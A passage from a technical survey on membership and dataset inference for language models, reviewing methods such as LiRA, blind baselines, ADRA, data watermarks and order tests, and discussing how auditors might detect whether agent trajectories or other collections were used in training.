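Suppose the leap-year record has an average loss of 1.50 under models that trained on it and 1.60 under models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the audited model's loss is 1.48, the ratio is $e^{2.8}$, so that loss is about 16 times as likely if the model trained on the record. For the software licence, the two curves might be almost identical. The ratio would then be close to one however low the loss was, and the test would correctly be inconclusive.

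Thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the most true positives for a fixed false positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates this test, since it reduces a whole model to one loss and assumes a bell-curve distribution. It still found ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates on an image classifier. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers widely regard LiRA as the best attack of its kind at very low false positive rates, and attacks that also use the weights do little better.

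LiRA's reference models should share the audited model's architecture, training procedure and kind of data, but an outsider can't afford to train a hundred copies of a commercial model. An auditor who has only models that weren't trained on the document can use a weaker version of LiRA to check whether the audited model's loss on the document is unusually low compared with theirs.

### Why early results were too good

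Many early tests on language models used WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 and whose non-members are articles from 2023 onwards. The training data of any model trained between those dates could include the first group but not the second, so the benchmark works even when the corpus is secret. However, the two groups also differ in topic.

Duan and colleagues used the Pythia models to show how much the choice of non-members matters. The models' training corpus, the Pile, has its own held-out test set, so members and non-members could come from the same source. They tested five scores on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and no AUC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia text, the reference-model score reached an AUC of 0.579 for the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards,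 the AUC for the same score and model rose to 0.796.

The newer articles share fewer phrases with the training data. In the Pile's own Wikipedia test set, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences also occur in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles. A model tends to have a higher loss on unfamiliar phrasing, and a test can wrongly count that higher loss as evidence of non-membership.

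Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify members (documents in the training data) without using the model. They looked for dates in the text or trained a simple classifier on its words, and these "blind" methods beat the best published attacks on all eight benchmarks tested. On WikiMIA, the blind classifier found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best attack that used a model found 43.2%. On BookMIA, whose non-members are books first published in 2023 or later, the blind method's AUC was 0.914 and the best attack's was 0.880.

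Members and non-members still differed when their dates were closer. One benchmark used arXiv preprints from February 2023 as members and preprints from March 2023 as non-members. The March preprints were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from a conference with a March deadline. At a false positive rate of 1%, the blind method found slightly more members (2.7%) than the best attack (2.5%), though both rates are low.

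These results show that the benchmarks cannot distinguish an attack that detects training from one that detects dates. They don't prove that the attacks relied on dates. A benchmark introduced after this criticism has the same problem. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) tests newer commercial models using Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from March to September 2025 as non-members.

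### The strongest attack on language models trained for the purpose

Poor results on the Pile could mean that the scores are weak, or that training leaves little trace of individual documents. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA at a scale that an auditor could not afford. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to about one billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a public corpus of web pages. The largest training sets had about 50 million documents. Members and non-members were chosen at random from the same pool, so their dates and topics matched.

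In the main experiment, each model made one pass over its data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for spending computing power efficiently. With 128 reference models for each attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

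Hayes and colleagues were surprised to find no clear trend between model size and attack success when the dataset grew with the model. When they kept the dataset the same size, larger models became easier to attack. More reference models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. With four reference models, LiRA's AUC was 0.594, while a rival attack designed to need fewer models reached 0.643.

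Repetition made a much larger difference. The attack had an AUC of 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model that saw its whole dataset once. On a model with the same architecture that trained twice on half of the data, and so processed the same number of tokens, the AUC was 0.744. It was only 0.628 after the first pass, so the second pass accounts for nearly all of the increase. The second pass made members easier to rank above non-members on average, but the attack did slightly worse at the very low false positive rates needed to confidently identify a document as a member.

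The attack becomes almost perfect when a model trains on the same documents enough times. For a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 524,000 documents, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it was close to 1 after 13. With about seven million documents, it reached only 0.797 after ten passes. A small set that a developer repeats many times is therefore far more exposed to the attack than ordinary web text. A single pass can also raise the AUC above 0.7 if the dataset is small relative to the model. The 140-million-parameter model reached 0.753 after one pass over a million documents.

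Test results for individual documents were unstable. Hayes and colleagues tested 64 models that had all trained on a given document and found that the estimated chance of identifying it as training data averaged 0.543, with a typical standard deviation of 0.143 across models. For many documents, training in a different random order could change the result. Documents that came late in training were easier to detect, and longer documents and those with unusual words often were too.

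In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores were not in the training data. None of the other 713 was practical to extract. For the easiest one, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating its next 50 tokens from the first 50. A test that relies on generated text could therefore miss training documents that LiRA detects.

These models are small, and the largest was trained on only about 20 billion tokens. Detection could be easier or harder on a commercial model, because more parameters seem to help and more training data seems to hurt. An auditor would also need to set a threshold that gives a known false positive rate. Hayes and colleagues call this an unsolved problem in practice because it depends on cooperation or data from developers and data owners.

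### Matched documents from every training stage

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests less compute-intensive scores on larger models. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer published the pretraining, mid-training and post-training data, so the researchers could check that documents labelled as members were in the corpus and that those labelled as non-members were not.

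The researchers used controls that most earlier benchmarks lacked. They took non-members from the same sources as members. If the developer had kept only pages above a quality score, the researchers took non-members from just below the cutoff and members from just above it. They matched dates where they had them, and chose members so that the two sets had similar overall word frequencies, numbers of documents and total lengths. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. They then ran a blind classifier of the kind Das and colleagues had used, and its average AUC in every domain was between 0.48 and 0.52.

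They then ran 18 tests on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, which Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores, reached without labelled examples. A method that learned from labelled members and non-members did no better, and it fell to 0.61 when it learned from other kinds of text. Min-K%++, which adds a correction to Min-K%, scored 0.56, compared with 0.66 for Min-K%. The scores improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and hardly at all after that.

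ReCaLL, which measures how a document's loss changes when known non-members come before it, is the clearest example of how much the choice of benchmark matters. In Yi and Li's experiments, its average AUC was about 0.85 on WikiMIA, the highest of any method they tried, but 0.46 on OLMo-Detect. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members did not always inflate the scores. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss score by 0.29 but lowered Zlib's by 0.31, so an auditor can't correct a result on unmatched data by subtracting a fixed amount.

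The results by stage are easy to misread. Zlib's average AUC was 0.59 for pretraining data, 0.78 for mid-training data and 0.67 for post-training data. One might conclude that models remember mid-training best, perhaps because the data is recent and selected. But most of the difference came from three sets of curated mathematics, meaning problems and solutions that people had assembled as a dataset rather than found on the web. Averaged over the eight best tests, the AUC was 0.88 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in the mid-training data. It was 0.90 and 0.74 for two sets of worked solutions used in post-training. For everything else the average was 0.59. Without curated mathematics, the stages scored 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. (Self-Critique, a test designed to detect data from reward-based training, scored only 0.47 on the post-training sets where it applied.)

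It is less clear why curated mathematics is so easy to detect. The subject alone can't explain it, because mathematical web pages scored 0.57 and mathematics questions from an online forum scored 0.61. The number of copies can't explain it either, because the general web pages appeared nine times each in the training data and scored 0.62, while the set that scored 0.90 had 1.25 copies per document. Reworded versions of the same problem, which developers often generate for mathematical training, may contribute, and a count of copies would miss them. The rigid format may also help, because if all the problems look alike, their losses before training should vary less, making a small drop from training easier to notice. Both explanations are speculative, but either could apply to agent trajectories.

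The pattern holds beyond OLMo 2. Five leading tests detected GSM8K problems on OLMo 3 with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00, but their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.64 on web text in two unrelated model families.

### Training a model to reconstruct the document

The tests described so far leave the audited model unchanged. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) suspected that weights hold traces of training data that cannot be detected from the loss, and that a little more training could bring them out. Their method, the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), requires a copy of the weights.

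The auditor splits each candidate document into a beginning and an ending. The model generates several continuations of the beginning, and reinforcement learning rewards those that resemble the real ending in their words, word order and longer phrases. After 30 to 200 rounds, the auditor samples new continuations and scores each document by how closely they match the real ending. The auditor hopes that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model can already produce, in which case the continuations should improve more for documents that were in the training data than for those that were not.

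There is an obvious risk that the reward itself teaches the model the endings. To limit this, ADRA compares each continuation with the real ending and seven endings from other candidates, and pays out for the best match. A variant, ADRA+, also uses a rough estimate $p$ of the chance that the document is a member, based on a score such as Min-K%. Its expected reward is

$$r = p\,c_{\text{all}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{others}},$$

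where $c_{\text{all}}$ is the best match among all eight endings and $c_{\text{others}}$ the best among the seven wrong ones. If a continuation has a similarity of 0.6 to the real ending and at most 0.2 to the others, the reward is 0.52 when $p = 0.8$ and 0.28 when $p = 0.2$. Likely members thus get a stronger push towards their real endings.

The table gives AUCs for ADRA+ and for the best test that left the model unchanged. For distillation, where one model trains on another's output, it gives AUCs for plain ADRA instead of ADRA+.

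| Test | How members and non-members differ | ADRA or ADRA+ | Best other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining* | | | |
| BookMIA | Non-members are newer books | 0.784 | 0.736 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Old and new versions of the same articles | 0.606 | 0.543 |
| Dolma3 arXiv | Non-members are newer papers | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| *Post-training* | | | |
| AIME problems | 2021–2024 against 2025 | 0.859 | 0.783 |
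| Olympiad problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Tulu 3, Aya | Developer included or left out | 0.665 | 0.680 |
| Tulu 3, WildChat | Developer included or left out | 0.656 | 0.662 |
| *Distillation* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | Non-members are from Gemini | 0.984 | 0.904 |
| Gemini traces | Non-members are from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.852 | 0.817 |

The highest scores come from the tests whose members and non-members are most poorly matched. The Dolma3 test, run on the open model Olmo 3, uses arXiv papers from a collection that ends in April 2023 as members and papers from 2025 or later as non-members. Yin and colleagues checked that the later papers were absent from the pretraining data, so the labels are right. But Das and colleagues had found usable differences between arXiv papers only a month apart, and the gap here is at least 20 months. A model with no knowledge of 2025 would have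 trouble reconstructing a paper about that year's methods, even if it had never trained on the older papers in the test.

The other scores on the Dolma3 test also suggest a mismatch. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.374, well below chance, which is hard to explain if the two sets differ only in membership. Sampling continuations without any extra training scored 0.815, so much of ADRA+'s 0.924 may reflect the difference in dates. Yin and colleagues report no blind classifier for this test. On BookMIA, Das and colleagues' blind classifier scored 0.914, far above ADRA+'s 0.784. Another useful check would be to run ADRA on a model trained on neither set.

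In ADRA's distillation test, the members were reasoning traces from one "teacher" model, and the non-members were another teacher's traces on the same problems. A student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces will tend to write like DeepSeek-R1, so it would probably also reconstruct DeepSeek-R1 traces it had never seen. The AUC of 0.984 is therefore strong evidence that ADRA can identify which teacher a student learned from, but it doesn't show that ADRA can identify which traces the student trained on. The test was also an easy case because the traces were the student's entire fine-tuning data.

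The fairest test uses olympiad problems, which Yin and colleagues split at random before fine-tuning a model on one part. ADRA+ scored 0.705, the reference-model method 0.703, and the best of the other methods 0.602. ADRA is still useful because it needs no reference model. It had a clearer advantage when the model had trained on reworded problems and the test used the originals. Plain ADRA scored 0.694, while the reference-model method fell to 0.601. This is some evidence that active training recovers traces that the loss misses, but the samples were small and the model had recently been fine-tuned on the data.

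### Near-duplicates, paraphrases and shared templates

Whether a reworded problem counts as a member depends on the definition. In the membership game, only an exact copy counts. Yin and colleagues also accept documents with the same meaning, which makes sense if the worry is that a developer trained on the answers to an exam. A court might want a definition between these two.

Duan and colleagues tested near-copies of training documents by replacing 5% of the tokens in members with similar words. They set the threshold so that the reference-model score would flag 10% of real non-members. It flagged only 4.0% of the altered arXiv papers and 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia articles, both below the rate for text the model had never trained on. A developer who rewrites documents before training could therefore use all of their content without being detected by such a test.

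The opposite error is also possible, because a new document can consist mostly of pieces that appear in the training data. In the Pile's held-out computer code, 76.9% of seven-word sequences on average also occur in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, Zlib's AUC on code rose from 0.690 to 0.908. They warn that this filter does not make the test fairer, since it keeps only the non-members least like the training data. OLMo-Detect's filter raises a similar concern, although Shi and colleagues matched the members to the remaining non-members.

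This overlap would badly distort membership tests on agent trajectories. Suppose the leap-year record has 2,000 tokens: 1,400 of instructions, tool descriptions and markers from the scaffold, 400 quoted from public code, and 200 unique to this run. The developer trains on thousands of other records from the same scaffold but leaves this one out. If that lowers the loss on the scaffold's text from 0.50 to 0.05 per token, the record's average loss falls by 0.315. Training on the record itself might also have lowered the loss on the 200 unique tokens from 2.0 to 1.8, reducing the average by another 0.02. The effect of the shared template is about 16 times as large as the effect of membership.

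An auditor could score only the 200 unique tokens and compare them with those of unused records from the same scaffold. This would remove most of the template's effect but leave little text to measure. Those tokens may also overlap with other records, because two attempts at the same repair will often run the same test, get the same error message and open the same file. A record that the developer left out may therefore closely resemble one that the developer used.

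Filtering out the overlap could leave no non-members to compare. Shi and colleagues had to drop arXiv papers from OLMo-Detect, along with mathematical proofs and code, because no candidate non-members in either category passed their filter. Trajectories with a long fixed template would probably fail the filter too, unless the auditor removed the template first. Rigid formats can also make a test rank non-members above members. ReCaLL's AUC on GSM8K was 0.10, because the known non-members that it places before a document served as examples of the format and made the members easier to predict.

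For many audits, whether the developer used a collection matters more than whether it used a particular record from it. The auditor can then pool weak evidence from many records. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when the auditor tests multiple documents together.

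## Testing whether a whole dataset was in the training data

Dataset inference works because a membership test that barely beats guessing on one document can become very reliable when an auditor averages its scores over thousands. Averaging cancels random noise but not consistent differences between the suspect collection and the texts the auditor compares it with, and critics doubt that anyone can rule out such differences.

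### How dataset inference works

Maini and colleagues explain their method with the case of an author who suspects that a developer trained on the author's books. An arbiter with access to the model's token probabilities runs the test:

1. The author supplies a suspect set, taken from the published books, and a held-out set that the developer cannot have seen. The two must come from the same distribution, so that neither is older, tidier or on different subjects. Unpublished drafts are one suggestion. The arbiter divides each set into parts A and B.
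2. For every text in part A, the arbiter computes 52 membership scores, among them the loss, Min-K%, Zlib and several comparisons with reference models.
3. The arbiter fits a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set a text came from, with 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts.
4. The arbiter applies the regression to part B and runs a t-test on whether suspect texts have a lower average than held-out texts. A small p-value counts as evidence of training.

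The regression combines many scores because different scores work on different kinds of text. One score based on swapping in synonyms worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on medical abstracts. Part B has to be separate from the texts used to fit the regression, because a regression with 52 inputs will always find some difference in those texts.

Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using the training and held-out texts of 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the test on the largest model gave p-values below their threshold of 0.1 for every subset, and often below $10^{-30}$. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. To check for false positives, they compared two 500-text halves of each held-out set, and no p-value fell below 0.1.

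The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because the way the researchers combined p-values makes false positives rare whenever the two sets match. They repeated each test on ten random splits and combined the p-values as $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, which can never be lower than the highest of the ten. If every split gives 0.3, the combined value is 0.97. The two sets matched here because they were halves of the same held-out set. An author's old drafts may not match the published work, so the result doesn't show that false positives would be rare in that case.

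The need for token probabilities is easier to avoid. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on part of the suspect data and measure how much its output changes. The output tends to change more if the model has trained on the data before. The method requires a model that customers can fine-tune.

### How many documents it takes

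Suppose that a membership score follows a bell curve for members and another of the same width for non-members, with the averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.53, which is close to guessing, corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.11. To detect that difference 95% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1%, an auditor needs

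$$n = \frac{2\,(2.33 + 1.64)^2}{d^2}$$

documents on each side, or about 2,800. With an AUC of 0.68, the best average on OLMo-Detect, $d$ is about 0.66 and 72 documents a side are enough.

Suppose the developer never used the suspect set, but the held-out documents are slightly harder to predict because drafts contain more typing errors. If this shifts the scores by the same 0.11 standard deviations, the test will falsely report training 95% of the time. The p-values would look just like those from real training, and testing more documents would only make them smaller.

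With 2,800 documents in each set, even a shift of 0.018 standard deviations between the sets raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. That shift corresponds to an AUC of 0.505. An auditor would need about 95,000 documents in each set to detect it reliably, so in practice nobody could check that two sets of drafts match that closely.

A membership test can separate two sets of text just because they were written at different times, even if the model trained on neither. Maini and colleagues found that Min-K%, one such test, separated older from newer Wikipedia text with an AUC of 0.7, though the Pythia models they tested had trained on none of it.

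Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying case in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*. They shuffled a single blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some and ran dataset inference on others left out of training. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment. In the mildest, the p-value was 0.002 even though a classifier using only the text could hardly distinguish the suspect posts from the held-out ones (AUC 0.52).

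Shuffling should have removed any trend in date or topic. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to each post having its own subject and vocabulary. If so, the test is probably partly at fault, because it treats five passages from one post as five independent pieces of evidence. Passages from the same post resemble each other, so a few unusual posts can skew the result. The text-only AUC rose to 0.586 when the researchers took 25 passages from each post. Counting posts instead of passages would be safer, but it would leave a much smaller sample.

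### The argument from false positives

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better comparison texts will not solve the problem. Their argument applies to single documents and whole collections alike:

1. Proof has to convince a third party, such as a judge. The accuser must therefore show that the test rarely accuses developers who did not use the data.
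2. That false positive rate is a fact about models trained without the data:
$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right].$$
Here $x$ is the disputed data, $D_0$ is the developer's corpus without it, $T$ is the test score and $S$ is the range of scores that leads to an accusation.
3. Estimating this rate takes a sample of such models. An outsider does not know the corpus or the training procedure, and could not afford to train the models anyway.
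4. Running the test on other unseen texts is no substitute, because it varies the text while keeping the model fixed.

Zhang and colleagues support the last step with an extreme example in which models not trained on $x$ have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by luck, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. An accuser who flags any text with a loss below 0.5 will measure a false positive rate of zero on the other texts, but the true rate for $x$ is one half.

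Pooling many documents weakens that example, since luck of this kind should mostly cancel out across a large collection. Pooling does not help with a second objection, which is that publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book was just as likely to be about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but not on any of the novels, would still have a lower loss on the published Harry Potter version than on a Leo Osborne draft, because Wikipedia has articles about Harry Potter. Held-out drafts therefore can't show how a model would treat a published book that it had not trained on.

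Some researchers instead compare texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff. This reduces differences in style, but the developer may have last collected texts from their source a year before the cutoff. The corpus would then contain none of the texts from just before the cutoff, even if the developer had used everything older.

The argument seems right about proof for ordinary text that is already public. Dataset inference can still be useful, because a regulator deciding whether to demand a developer's records can act on less than proof. *idSCD* (2026), which looks for signs of particular datasets in a model's weights, likewise advises treating its results only as statistical evidence.

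Zhang and colleagues also identify conditions under which proof is possible. One is that the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage in response to a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Another is that the data's owner made a random choice before publication. Suppose the owner draws a string at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$, and nothing else on the web depends on the draw. If a model never trained on the string, its loss on that string is no more likely to be low than its loss on any other string in the set. The auditor ranks the losses of all the strings and makes an accusation if the chosen string has one of the $k$ lowest. The false positive rate is then at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$, whatever the model and whatever else is in its corpus. With 1,000 possible strings and $k = 10$, it is at most 1%.

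### Strings inserted before publication

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) turned this principle into a practical test. The owner adds the same secret random string to many documents before releasing them, perhaps hiding it in a web page's code. An auditor later compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on newly generated random strings. In a second version, the owner replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, in a random pattern that readers cannot see.

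Strings were easier to detect when they were longer or appeared in more documents, although going beyond about 200 documents helped little. To test a large model, Wei and colleagues used hashes (long, nearly random codes) that programmers had posted on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reliably recognized hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. One very long hash was easy to detect after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak results because most of the repeats were in one document.

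BLOOM's corpus had 341 billion tokens, so the same relative frequency in a ten-trillion-token corpus would mean about 2,600 occurrences. The number needed could be lower, since Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize inserted strings better.

The auditor thus needs token probabilities, an owner who prepared the documents in advance, and a developer who did not remove the strings. Later methods try to make the marks harder to remove. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants plausible invented facts, which an auditor can test by asking questions, even after post-training and without token probabilities. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces unpredictable words with even less predictable synonyms. Six marked records were enough for a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 unmarked ones, though the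 tests used models that were fine-tuned or further pretrained on the marked text. Choosing synonyms for their unpredictability makes training easier to detect, but because the choice is not random, the method does not put a limit on false positives.

### Tests of data order

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that uses the random order of questions in an exam-style benchmark, as Wei and colleagues describe. If the publisher shuffled the questions before release, the published order should be no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss under a model that was not trained on the file. If the published order has a lower loss than all of 999 random reorderings, the p-value is 0.001. The auditor needs only the file and the model's token probabilities, but the test depends on that shuffling and on the developer having kept neighbouring questions together in training.

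*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of one model's training data to test whether a second model derives from it. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. If the developer shuffled the data, a correlation between an example's position in training and its loss under the second model is evidence that the second model derives from the first. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is not statistically significant with 10,000 passages but gives a p-value of about $10^{-23}$ with a million. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

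This test checks whether one model descends from another. The auditor needs at least part of the ordered training record, which rules it out for an author with a complaint. The test could still help a regulator check a record that a developer has handed over. In one case, it showed with a p-value of $10^{-60}$ that a widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the Pile from the one in its documentation. But a developer could delete every agent trajectory from the record before disclosing it, and the remaining documents would still pass the test.

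### Synthetic comparison texts

All of these guarantees depend on a random choice made before training, so an owner who made no such choice can't rely on them. Zhao and colleagues propose generating a held-out set for these owners. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a language model on some of them. They then give the model the beginnings of the other passages, and it generates new endings. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set.

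Generated text differs from human text, so the method must also correct for that difference. One classifier is trained to distinguish real endings from generated ones using only the words. A second classifier also receives the audited model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the auditor concludes that the model was trained on the dataset.

On 16 subsets of the Pile, every set the model had trained on gave a p-value of 0.04 or less, and every unused set gave one above 0.05. But four of the unused sets had p-values of only 0.06 to 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the original method's threshold of 0.1.

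The correction assumes that membership scores can add information only if the model trained on the data. That is doubtful, because a large model's losses may reveal that a text is machine-generated in ways that a small classifier misses. The second classifier did better than the first on seven of the 16 unused sets, though never significantly. The Harry Potter problem also remains, since a model trained on text about a book will assign higher probability to its real sentences than to invented ones. The auditor needs several thousand passages, token probabilities and the means to fine-tune a model, but does not need to arrange anything beforehand. The test provides evidence, but its false positive rate is not guaranteed.

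### Estimating how much of a dataset the developer used

Yes-or-no tests can be erratic when a developer trains on only part of a dataset. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, found that these tests might report use when half of a dataset was in the training data but no use when 60% was. They propose dataset usage cardinality inference, which instead estimates the fraction used.

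The method starts with a membership guess for every record and corrects the total for known errors:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{share of records flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a test flags 40% of members and 20% of non-members. If it flags 30% of a collection, the estimated share of members is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20), or 50%, rather than the 30% a simple count would give.

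The correction depends on knowing both error rates accurately. Most tests on pretraining data are about as weak as one that flags 12% of members and 10% of non-members. If such a test flags 11% of the collection, the estimate is again 50%. But if the true false positive rate is 11% rather than 10%, the right answer is zero.

Tong and colleagues measure the error rates on reference models, each trained on a random half of the dataset, so they need to know how the developer trained the audited model. With eight reference models, the worst average error in each image-classifier setting was between 2 and 11 percentage points. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on varying shares of 50 books published in 2023. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

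| Share of the books used | Counting flagged passages | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| 40% | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 24.5 | 5.7 |

The corrected estimate is more accurate than the uncorrected one throughout the range, but it is least accurate when none of the books were in the training data, where an error means falsely accusing the developer. An estimate of 15% would therefore be weak evidence that the developer had used any of the books.

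The reference models also require a lot of compute. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, calculate that a single one for an image generator of 1.5 billion parameters would take more than 1,500 hours on an A100 chip. Their method compares the suspect images with synthetic variations and took about 43 minutes, with an average error of 6 points on that model. They tested it only on image generators and left out the case where none of the dataset was used, which they say dataset inference already covers.

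### Which test suits a public trajectory collection

An auditor who wants to know whether a developer trained on a public collection of agent trajectories usually arrives too late to insert anything into it. Order tests are also unlikely to work, because developers normally shuffle records before training, and a trajectory of 20,000 tokens leaves little room for another in the model's context window. Synthetic endings would be misleading, because a generator would have to invent file contents and command results, while the audited model may know the real ones from public code.

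Ordinary dataset inference is more likely to work on trajectories than on novels, because an auditor can generate more trajectories. If the publisher recorded which model and scaffold produced the collection, the auditor can run them again on the same tasks and compare each published record with a new attempt. This also deals with the problem of shared templates, since both sets would contain the same scaffold text. Similar errors occur with other kinds of data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often flag close neighbours of training records, and *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) showed that an early version of dataset inference wrongly flagged models trained on different data from the same distribution.

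The match would still have to be extremely close. Software packages and their error messages change, and the company behind the original model may have updated or withdrawn it. Records from the same code repository also resemble each other, as do passages from the same blog post, so 20,000 records from 100 repositories may provide far less evidence than 20,000 independent ones.

The soundest test for an existing collection may use the random identifiers that software writes into many trajectories, such as session numbers and temporary folder names. Most appear in only one record, far fewer than the 90 occurrences needed for detection in BLOOM. An auditor could pool them by ranking the real identifier in each record against random alternatives in the same position and averaging the ranks. If training shifted the average rank by 0.05 standard deviations, about 6,300 records would be enough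 for 95% power at a false positive rate of 1%.

None of the works above tried this, and the real shift could be much smaller. The auditor would have to score only the first appearance of each identifier, since a model can copy later ones from the context. The auditor would also have to draw the alternatives exactly as the software drew the originals. A developer who converted the records to another format might have removed the identifiers, and the test would then find nothing.

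Estimating the fraction used would be even harder, because developers are likely to keep successful runs and discard failures. Tong and colleagues simulated selective use of a dataset by choosing records according to how much they were expected to matter in training. Their method's worst average error on image data rose from 6 points to 11, even with reference models that an auditor of a commercial language model could not train.

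Publishers of new datasets could make this testing much easier by putting one secret random string in several thousand records and withholding a random tenth of the tasks. A test for the string would have a bounded false positive rate, and the withheld tasks would provide a held-out set produced with the same software and model in the same month.

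## Estimating the data mixture from text the model generates

Dataset inference needs a collection to test, and an auditor has none if the developer produced its data in-house or bought it privately. The auditor can still sample text from the model and measure how much of it is code, web text or something else. For a base model, these shares should roughly match the training data if the prompt doesn't suggest a topic. In tests on models with published corpora, the method often works well for web pages, which usually make up most of the corpus. It works poorly for small categories and for categories that resemble each other.

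### Why generated text reflects the corpus

The simplest way to avoid suggesting a topic is to give the model only a start token, the marker that many developers put at the beginning of every training document. The model then generates a document one token at a time, with the temperature set to 1 so that each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns it.

Training pushes these probabilities towards the proportions in the corpus. Suppose that 80% of the documents are prose and 20% are code, and that the first token shows which kind a document is. If the model starts a document as prose with probability $q$, its average loss on that token is at least

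$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q).$$

This is 0.545 at $q = 0.9$ and reaches its minimum of 0.500 at $q = 0.8$. A model that has learned its corpus well should therefore write code in about a fifth of its samples.

That fifth is a share of documents, so a long document counts the same as a short one. The trajectories in the earlier example, which made up 0.1% of the documents and 2% of the tokens, would account for only one sample in a thousand. The auditor would have to know how long the training documents were to convert the share of documents into a share of tokens.

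### Evidence from models with known corpora

In *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024), Liang, Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on MAP-NEO 7B, an open model with a documented corpus. They generated 100,000 texts from the start token and sorted them into categories with a classifier that was more than 90% accurate. The estimated shares were about right for Common Crawl and code, which were large parts of the corpus, but not for the other categories.

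Classifier errors could explain much of this, because mislabeling a small fraction of a large category can add more samples to a small category than actually belong there. If 70% of the samples are web pages and the classifier mistakes 3% of them for books, the share of books rises by 2.1 percentage points even if the model never writes one. Liang and colleagues also try to prove that the generated shares determine the training shares, but their proof is invalid because it equates the chance of generating any text in a category with the average chance of generating one particular text from it.

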